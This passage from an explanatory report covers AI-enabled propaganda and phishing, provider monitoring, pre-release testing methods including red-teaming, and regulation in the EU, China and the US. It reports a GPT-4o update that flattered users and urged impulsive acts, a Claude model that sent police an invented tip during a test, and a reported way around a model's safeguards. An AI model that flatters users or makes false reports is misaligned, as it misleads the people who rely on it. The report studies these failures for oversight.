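The operation was rated 5 because of a different trick. The operators reported that they had posed by email as an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed many Poles. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for Bandera's supporters. The email worked because schools act on messages from the education authority, and nothing in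 these accounts indicates that it needed a language model.

A denial shows that a false claim reached officials, not that the public believed it, and nobody measured whether either operation changed opinions. The operators' own reports are also poor evidence, since OpenAI found that they had claimed credit for unrelated events. OpenAI chooses what to publish and rates the operations itself. CyberScoop notes that the company isn't neutral about foreign opposition to data centres, which it wants to build. The 30 cases include only operations that used OpenAI's models and were caught, and a more careful operation might have been more or less effective.

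### Fraud and impersonation

Unlike propaganda, which needs a large audience, fraud can be profitable with only a few victims. The most common form of fraud in text is phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a bank, an employer or a friend and asks the recipient to click a link, share a password or make a payment.

The most direct evidence on generated phishing is a small experiment that Heiding and colleagues published in 2024. They sent emails to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked the link:

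| Email | Clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary mass phishing message | 12% |
| Personal message by human experts | 54% |
| Personal message by an AI system working alone | 54% |
| Personal message by an AI system with human help | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI could have been about 25 percentage points better or worse than the experts. But the advantage of personal messages over mass ones is too large to be chance. The experiment measured only clicks, so it can't show how many people would have gone on to lose money.

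If a model is about as convincing as an expert, its main contribution is to make the expert's work cheap. Sending a message pays when

$$p \times v > c$$

A scam message is profitable when the chance that the recipient pays, multiplied by the average amount taken, exceeds the cost of the message. If victims lose $500 on average, a personal message that takes $10 of someone's time is profitable only if more than 2% of recipients fall for it. If a model cuts the cost to 10 cents, that threshold drops to one recipient in 5,000. Scammers can then profit from targeting people with modest savings, whom nobody would have researched by hand.

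Official loss figures don't show how often this happens. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024, but that total covers internet crime of all kinds, including telephone fraud and fake investment sites. Victims seldom know whether a model wrote the message. Even a perfect count of frauds that involved generated text would overstate AI's contribution, because many of the same criminals would have sent messages anyway. For example, if $40 million of losses involved generated text, and the fraudsters would have taken $30 million of that with messages they wrote themselves, AI added $10 million.

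AI providers have found criminals using their chatbots for long deceptions as well as single emails. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, has a chapter on romance scams, in which a fraudster pretends to be in love with the victim. The chapter doesn't show how much more criminals earn by using chatbots.

### Harmful advice and encouragement

Some people try to use AI to write attacks on a particular person. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for short insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. The models refused to write personal attacks on him. Refusal is the defence that takes the least effort, since it stops the text before anyone has to detect it, but the same users could write the insults themselves or try another model.

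The word "misuse" fits less well when the person at risk is the user. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. But if a person in distress asks a model to approve a harmful plan, nobody is deceiving anyone. The harm comes from the model's agreement, so it is closer to the sycophancy described earlier than to propaganda or fraud.

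OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. A bad reply could have affected any of them, but the estimate doesn't measure how many were affected. Some may have been helped, and nobody knows what the same people would have done without a chatbot.

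### How providers monitor use

Providers look for misuse by using automatic classifiers to scan conversations and flag those that resemble known abuse. Staff review some of the flagged conversations and look for other accounts that belong to the same people. The provider can then ban the accounts, pass information to the authorities or other companies, and publish a threat report. Companies say little about the details. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* quotes OpenAI as saying that it invests in teams and AI tools to find misuse, but the company had not answered when Dark Reading asked exactly what it does.

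Misuse is rare, so a classifier raises many false alarms, as it does when a university checks essays, and people have to review what it flags. If one conversation in 100,000 belongs to a covert campaign, a classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 real cases and about 100,000 innocent ones in 100 million conversations. At 200 conversations per reviewer per day, checking every flagged conversation would take about 500 reviewers a full day. Investigators can do better by looking for patterns across accounts, such as many users submitting nearly identical requests, but they still have to read some conversations to find out what is going on.

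Most of the people who would lose privacy have done nothing wrong. In this example, strangers would read more than 100 innocent conversations for every real case. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels at work, and an ordinary volunteer writing leaflets for a political campaign may look suspicious. Both of the October operations used virtual private networks to hide their locations from OpenAI, and a dissident hiding his location from his own government looks much the same. A provider that keeps fewer records protects such users but has less evidence to investigate when it finds an operation.

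Monitoring can reveal activity that detectors can't, because detectors analyze only the finished text. The Russian operators gave ChatGPT their internal reports, so OpenAI could read about forged emails and invented personas that ChatGPT had not helped create. Linvill thinks this habit helped get them caught. Other operators can easily avoid the mistake by not sharing such reports.

Many requests look innocent. Asking a chatbot to improve the English of an article about Iran is ordinary editing, and becomes misuse only when the article appears under a false name. The first of the Iranian articles came out 15 months before OpenAI announced the bans. False text can go unnoticed even inside a company. Bot Mutiny reports that one of Anthropic's Claude models sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder during a test. This was an error, not misuse, but the company took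 two months to detect and report it, which the police called unacceptable.

The largest gap in monitoring is open-weight models, because developers can't track or ban people who run them on their own computers. Even small ones can persuade people. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, had a persuasive effect of about 6 points. When a second model picked the best of its draft replies, the effect rose to about 9 points, as much as that of an unmodified GPT-4o from August 2024.

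That example is a little less alarming than it looks. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 persuasive conversations, so OpenAI could in principle have noticed the training. But someone with enough data could train an open model to make the selections, and no provider would see it.

### Does the harm depend on trust or on volume?

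Two thought experiments help show which remedies would work. In the first, readers judge the accuracy of every text perfectly. In the second, generated text costs as much as text written by a person.

| Misuse | If readers judged accuracy perfectly | If text cost as much as human writing | Remedy that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass comments | Little change, since few people read them | Most would disappear | Limits on new accounts and automated posting |
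| Articles under invented names | Accurate articles would still get through | Little change at seven a month | Editors check that the author exists |
| Personal phishing | Most would fail | Only wealthy targets would be worth it | Confirming requests by another route; delays on unusual payments |
| Persuasive conversations | False claims would stop working, true ones wouldn't | The advantage over expert persuaders would disappear | Higher standards of accuracy for the model |
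| Encouragement of harmful plans | Some users would ignore it | Fewer people could get it at any hour | Changes to how the model replies |

In the two campaigns of October 2026, misplaced trust did more damage than the ease of generating text. Readers mostly trusted a source, such as a news outlet, a research centre or an education authority, and had no reason to think about language models. A school that telephones the authority before acting on an odd instruction is safe from this kind of forgery, whether a person or a model wrote it. Labels on AI-generated text would have helped little, since they depend on the publisher's honesty.

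Advice to spot fraud by looking for spelling mistakes is now out of date, and someone who receives one well-written, personal message has little to go on in the text itself. It is safer to ignore the text and check the request, for example by calling the bank on the number printed on the card. Banks can also hold back a first payment to a new account, and email services can block senders who fail an identity check, without relying on the victim's judgement. These measures work equally well against fraud that doesn't use AI, so they are worthwhile even if AI's share of the losses is small.

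Providers have the most influence in political conversation, because the audience can't sort true claims from false ones and labels have not been shown to reduce the model's persuasive effect. A provider can train its model to make fewer false claims, and the British study suggests that this need not make it less persuasive. The model could then out-argue professionals with accurate facts, which many people would consider campaigning rather than misuse.

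The developer of an open-weight model has to do this work, including any tests for misuse, before release because it can't reliably withdraw the model afterwards.

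## What can tests before release reveal?

A test before release can prove that a model has a particular fault, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has none. Developers and outside researchers use four main kinds:

| Test | What happens | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed question set | The model answers prepared questions | Easy to repeat for every new version | No user takes part |
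| Simulated users | A second model plays the user | Many conversations at low cost | The simulation may not behave like people |
| Red-teaming | Testers try to make the model produce harmful output | Can find faults that no question set covers | Doesn't show how common a fault is |
| Trial with real users | People do tasks with and without the model | Measures what people do with the answers | Slow, and usually too small to catch rare failures |

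A fixed question set can also test how a tool's advice changes with the details of a case. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions that varied details such as the patient's sex or whether a friend played down the symptoms. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised getting checked within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice often changed when friends or family played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care. The researchers ran the test after the tool launched in January 2026, but the same method could be used before release.

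Tests can also include a conversation by simulating the user. *DischargeBench* (2026) has a model explain hospital discharge instructions to virtual patients, who differ in personality and in how well they understand health information. The test uses 320 cases based on real hospital records, and another model grades the conversations. Simulation also lets researchers control what the user believes. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient holds a fixed belief about the diagnosis while each of nine models plays the clinician, so researchers can compare how readily each one gives in.

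Red-teaming is a deliberate search for bad behaviour in a model. One harmful reply proves that the model has a fault. If the testers find nothing, the model may be safe, or they may have lacked the skill or time to find a fault.

### A medical trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared all of these methods except red-teaming. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

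The participants, 1,298 adults in the UK, imagined that they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. An answer counted as naming a relevant condition if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

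The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Chose the right course of action alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking with a participant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

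Despite these results, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. A company that surveyed only user satisfaction would have thought the assistant was helping.

The gap between the models alone and the people using them may partly come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition listed was a match, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. This matters less for the comparison with the control group, since people in every group answered the same question. The participants also weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would.

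### Where the information went

In 100 typical cases, a model given the full scenario would name a relevant condition in about 95. In conversation with a participant, the model would name one in about 69, and the participant's final answer would include one in fewer than 35.

Missing information explains part of the drop from 95 to 69. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user began with only some of the important symptoms, and in nine of those the user never added any more. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details a doctor would have asked for. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

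A small omission by a user could be dangerous. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, though Bean and colleagues treat the different advice as inconsistency. The model's mistake was to reassure the first person without asking how the headache began.

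The models also made other errors. Two replies focused too much on a minor detail in the user's message, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, and one conversation included both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The drop from 69 to under 35 happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. In about half of those conversations, the participant left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that participants finally named. Choosing at random from the model's suggestions would have worked almost as well, so users had the same trouble telling good answers from bad that Steyvers and colleagues found with exam questions.

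### Why the cheaper tests missed it

Bean and colleagues checked whether a standard benchmark would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while its users were right less than 20% of the time.

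A medical exam question gives the relevant symptoms, and a multiple-choice question also lists the possible answers, so a model can pass without having to find out what a patient has left unsaid or make its advice clear enough to follow. Benchmarks can also exaggerate differences between models. In *ChatBench* (2025), GPT-4o led the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percentage points when each answered alone, but the gap could shrink to 5 points when people used them.

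Simulated patients came closer. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them. The simulation therefore reproduced roughly half of the drop from 94.9%. But it couldn't show which scenarios would cause trouble. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people using GPT-4o did only about 3 points better at choosing a course of action and no better at naming a condition. (With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are rough, and a moderate relationship is still possible.)

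Real people's choices also varied much more than those of simulated patients. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one. A language model playing a patient probably reports symptoms more completely than a person does and interprets another model's reply more easily.

Simulators may improve if developers train them on real conversations. *ChatBench* reports large gains from this, but even the best simulators' results correlated at only 0.63 with those of real users. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) raises the possibility that the choice of training conversations also affects which assistant looks best. Simulated users are good for finding faults quickly, but passing a test with them can't replace a trial with people.

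### What newer models might change

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models. Models have become much better at diagnosis since then. On *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test of clinical assessment, GPT-4o gets 66.4% of diagnoses right and Claude Opus 5 gets 90.7%. Opus 5 also covers more of the questions a clinician must ask (89.9% against 79.5%). Yet it passes only 29.4% of cases by the strictest standard, partly because it often fails to use the required tools.

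In the Oxford trial, the models named a relevant condition in nearly every case when they had the full facts, so better diagnosis alone would not have helped much, but a model that asked better questions might have. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with 13,917 people who described their own symptoms in the Fitbit app. Each person talked to a Gemini model that followed one of five randomly assigned sets of instructions. One set let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four made the model interview the user before giving its final list of possible diagnoses, and these lists were 27.6% more accurate on average. It made no significant difference whether the model asked standard medical questions or chose its own.

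This is good evidence that a developer can recover some of the information that users leave out. But Breda and colleagues counted a list as accurate if the right diagnosis was among its top five. They didn't measure whether users picked the right diagnosis from the list or sought the right care, which is where the Oxford participants lost the most. The accuracy figure is also based on only the 1,228 people, about 9% of the total, who reported a diagnosis from a clinician.

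### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A trial with real users can also fail if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company had to withdraw within days of its release. Before release, OpenAI ran safety tests and question sets on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Expert staff also talked with the model in what they informally called "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried it, and the company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which version they preferred and how they used it.

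OpenAI's update to GPT-4o generally did well on the question sets, and users seemed to like it. Some expert testers worried about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but their reviews didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no release test measured it, and the safety tests mostly dealt with malicious users. The company went ahead despite the testers' concerns because of the users' reactions.

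The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. It flattered them, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI clearly saw the problem by Sunday, changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial combined to cause the problem. One rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The user trial had the same weakness as the training, because both relied on what people liked, and people tend to like replies that take their side.

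OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when user ratings are good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. The company still decides whether a problem is serious enough to stop a release, and these promises include no threshold for that decision.

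A fixed set of questions could probably have caught this fault. Researchers can easily check whether a model endorses bad behaviour, as Cheng and colleagues did with thousands of prompts, but a company has to think of a fault before it can write questions about it.

### Measuring whether a model helps people do harm

Red-teaming can reveal that a model will give out dangerous information, but not whether anyone could use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that require skills relevant to biological weapons.

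Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Models had done better than experts on written biology tests. As in the medical trial, those strong test results did not lead to better results for the people using the models, though here that was reassuring.

Too few people finished to show that the models gave no help. The result is compatible with AI making success 2.6 times as likely or three quarters less likely. The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks, and an analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though it didn't rule out no effect. The models date from mid-2025, and a repeat with models from late 2026 could turn out differently.

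### A release test for over-reliance

None of the tests OpenAI described would have shown how often people accept a model's mistakes. To measure this better, Ibrahim and colleagues propose counting how many of an answer's words or suggestions a person adopts, rather than recording only whether the person accepts it. They also propose tracking clicks on sources, follow-up questions and confidence, or mood and stress when the advice is personal.

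Their most ambitious proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome. A person over-relies if they use the model and fail to reach their goal, and under-relies if they fail without it when only using it would have brought success. This is hard to apply to one individual because luck affects the outcome and nobody can observe what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. A randomly assigned comparison group solves both problems on average.

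A release test for a health assistant could combine these ideas with the design of the Oxford trial. Suppose a developer recruits 2,000 adults who resemble the expected users, including people who read poorly or have rarely used a chatbot. Half use the assistant and half use whatever they normally would. Everyone works through ten written scenarios and decides what to do in each.

The assistant gives and defends a planted error in one randomly chosen scenario per person. The errors should be mistakes the model made in earlier tests, because invented ones could be easier or harder to spot. An error rate of one in ten is more realistic than the 50% used in many experiments. Participants learn afterwards which advice was false.

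Planting errors in an assistant's answers makes it much easier to measure how often those errors mislead people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with an assistant that had no planted errors. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the physician began with the right answer and the assistant was wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions. The physicians kept their right answer in 64.6% of these, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 78%. In the proposed test, all 1,000 people with the assistant would see a planted error.

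The pass mark should depend on the mistakes that the assistant adds, since people also make mistakes without it. A regulator might require that a planted error cause fewer than 10 extra mistakes per 100 people, with 95% confidence. If 15% of those with the assistant make the planted mistake and 8% of the comparison group make the same one unaided, the difference is 7 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is

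$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{1000} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1000}} \approx 0.028$$

The true difference could therefore be as high as 9.8 points, and the assistant just passes. With 200 people in each group, the margin would be 6.2 points, and the same assistant would fail.

An assistant whose advice everyone ignored would also meet this standard, so the test needs another condition that people must do clearly better with the assistant when its advice is right. Suppose that, per 100 uses, right advice adds 12 successes and wrong advice adds 7 mistakes, and that 5% of the assistant's advice is wrong in ordinary use. Then 100 ordinary uses add 11.4 successes (95% of 12) and 0.35 mistakes (5% of 7). The assistant does more good than harm unless a mistake does more than about 33 times as much harm as a success does good. A mistake about a drug dose could well be that harmful, so the pass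 mark has to depend on the use.

A large company could easily afford such a test. Bean and colleagues paid their participants about £2,900 in total, and even paying 2,000 people £20 each would cost £40,000, plus the cost of running the test. The researchers would have to keep the scenarios secret, or a developer could train the model to do well on them. A single session can't detect the slower harms that worry Ibrahim and colleagues, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

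### How many trials rule out a rare failure?

A test with no failures can still leave room for a worrying failure rate. If a model fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

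| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

In April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 50,000 failures a week. To rule out even that rate, testers would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, over 12 times as many as the Oxford trial collected.

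Software can run 30,000 simulated conversations, but a grader has to recognise the failures. If an automatic grader misses half of them, a clean result rules out only failure rates above 2 in 10,000. The trials also have to resemble real use. Rewording one question 300 times mostly tests that question, and the 600 answers in each of the Oxford groups came from only ten scenarios. Red-teaming helps because testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur.

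### Updates, new users and new instructions

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, a senior researcher on the Oxford trial, compares testing with real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines. Unlike a medicine, whose ingredients stay the same, a chatbot may change soon after its trial. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, or one every ten weeks. Bean and colleagues needed nearly eight weeks just to collect their data. A company could run question sets and simulations on every update and save trials with people for larger changes, but it would have to judge in advance which changes those are, and OpenAI had expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle.

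The users change too. When Breda and colleagues tested their system on 1,509 people from a general American panel, who had a different mix of illnesses, it was 72.6% accurate, compared with 77.7% for the Fitbit users. The drop was modest, and both groups were American adults who had volunteered for research. People may also start using a model for new purposes. OpenAI admitted that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus of its work before the April update, although many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for it.

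Deployers can change a model's behaviour without changing the model itself. The five versions of Google's symptom checker differed only in their instructions, yet the interviews were much more accurate than the user-led chats. Access to documents can matter as much. In the study of physicians' reliance, researchers also tested models alone on recent skin cases, using only questions for which their search system found enough evidence. Searching medical texts raised the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 3 model from 37.5% to 60.2%, but GPT-5's only from 77.1% to 80.5%. A hospital that adds its own instructions and documents creates a system that the provider never tested and that may be better or worse than the original.

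A provider can respond by releasing a new version to a small share of its users first. In 2025, 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users was 5 million people, enough to reveal failures far too rare to show up in any trial. But an early release exposes real people to those failures, and it works only if the company measures the harm. OpenAI's small user trial in April 2025 had the right kind of users but mainly recorded whether they were pleased.

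## What rules apply before release today?

In December 2026, a company can release a general-purpose chatbot in the European Union or the United States without approval from any authority. EU law requires providers to test the most powerful models and notify the European Commission. US federal law requires neither step, though several companies let the government test their models and six have agreed to hire outside auditors. Both the EU and the US require approval for certain uses, and the main example is software sold as a medical device. China requires something close to approval for public chatbots.

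### Testing and notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for uses of AI. The model rules have applied since August 2025 to new general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Their providers must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties sets a maximum error rate.

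A provider has further duties if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model (including by red-teaming), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

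Providers don't need the Commission's consent to release a model. But the Commission's AI Office can demand information about a model and test it, and the Commission can order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers, up to the same limits as for breaches of Article 50.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Those who sign it must assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, manipulation of large numbers of people, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also report to the AI Office on each model around the time of its release and, in most cases, have independent evaluators test it.

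Manipulation covers some of the persuasion described in the section on misuse. Users' misplaced trust is harder to classify as a systemic risk. The Act's definition of that term includes serious harm to public health, so a provider could decide that bad medical advice to millions of people qualifies. But the code doesn't require anyone to measure how often users accept wrong answers.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses deal more directly with trust in AI output. These uses include screening job applicants, marking exams, deciding on loans and triaging emergency patients. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone asks it about a loan. The provider of a high-risk system must test it, state its accuracy in the instructions and design it so that a person can oversee it. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to stay aware that they may rely too readily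 on its output.

Awareness is a weak safeguard, since most warnings and displays that researchers have tested didn't help people reject wrong answers while still accepting right ones. Article 14 also sets no limit on how many wrong answers the overseers may accept. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, and national authorities supervise it afterwards. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and many products, such as medical devices.

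These duties aren't in force yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

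The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. It added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

### Approval in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China for any service offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers almost every public chatbot, but not software that a company uses only internally.

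The procedure has four steps:

1. The company tests its training data and its model's answers and writes up the results.
2. It submits them to the regulator's provincial office, whose staff can try the model themselves.
3. The provincial office passes a satisfactory application to the national regulator, which can ask for changes.
4. The regulator adds the service to a public list, and the company displays the filing number to users.

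The filing requirement is in effect an approval requirement, because the company has to wait until officials accept the filing. The national regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, a company had to test its model with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit kept a company from passing with a model that refused everything. A national standard with similar requirements replaced the document in November 2025.

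Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy and other people's rights. Inaccurate content is on the list mainly for sensitive uses, such as medical information and psychological counselling. The tests therefore only partly cover false content, and a pass mark of 90% allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. The tests also examine only what the model writes, so they can't show whether users would notice a mistake.

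### Voluntary testing in the United States

American policy changed quickly after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. The government could already test models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

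CAISI's agreements let it test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so evaluators can see what the model can do. Testing these versions is a sensible way for evaluators to measure whether a model could help a hacker, but they can learn little from it about how the finished chatbot behaves with an ordinary user. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI's announcement doesn't mention any result that would block a release.

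The day after that announcement, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a much stricter approach, according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Under a possible executive order, companies would release models that might create vulnerabilities only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine.

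The White House soon backed away from the comparison. Castro writes in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, said the government was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

A draft order from May would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. President Trump postponed the signing ceremony because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's lead in AI. He signed a revised order on 2 June, as the Associated Press's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reports.

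*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a three-part process. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking skill to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Finally, the developer and the government choose which partners get early access in order to protect hospitals, banks and other critical services.

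All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order bars using the section to create a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow or 30 days isn't long enough to find the risks.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to stop any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic shut down both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique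 revealed only minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

The government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours before launch trying to break those safeguards. That testing gave Anthropic no legal protection, because no law defines what a model must do to pass. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

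The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". It notes that OpenAI reportedly delayed GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, and that outsiders don't know what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The description fits OpenAI's delay better than Anthropic's case, because Fable 5 was already on the market and the order worked more like a product recall than a refusal of approval. But a company that fears a recall may well ask for permission first, even if no law requires it.

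The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found on 13 October that it was still unpublished and that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

According to Fortune (2026), the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment that logs access during the 30-day review, and even the developer's employees would have limited use of it. Fortune also reports that developers of open-weight models didn't know whether they could submit theirs, and that some feared losing customers to closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. That fear is reasonable, because customers might take "tested by the government" to mean that a model's answers are reliable, although the order provides only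 for tests of hacking skill.

### Outside auditors

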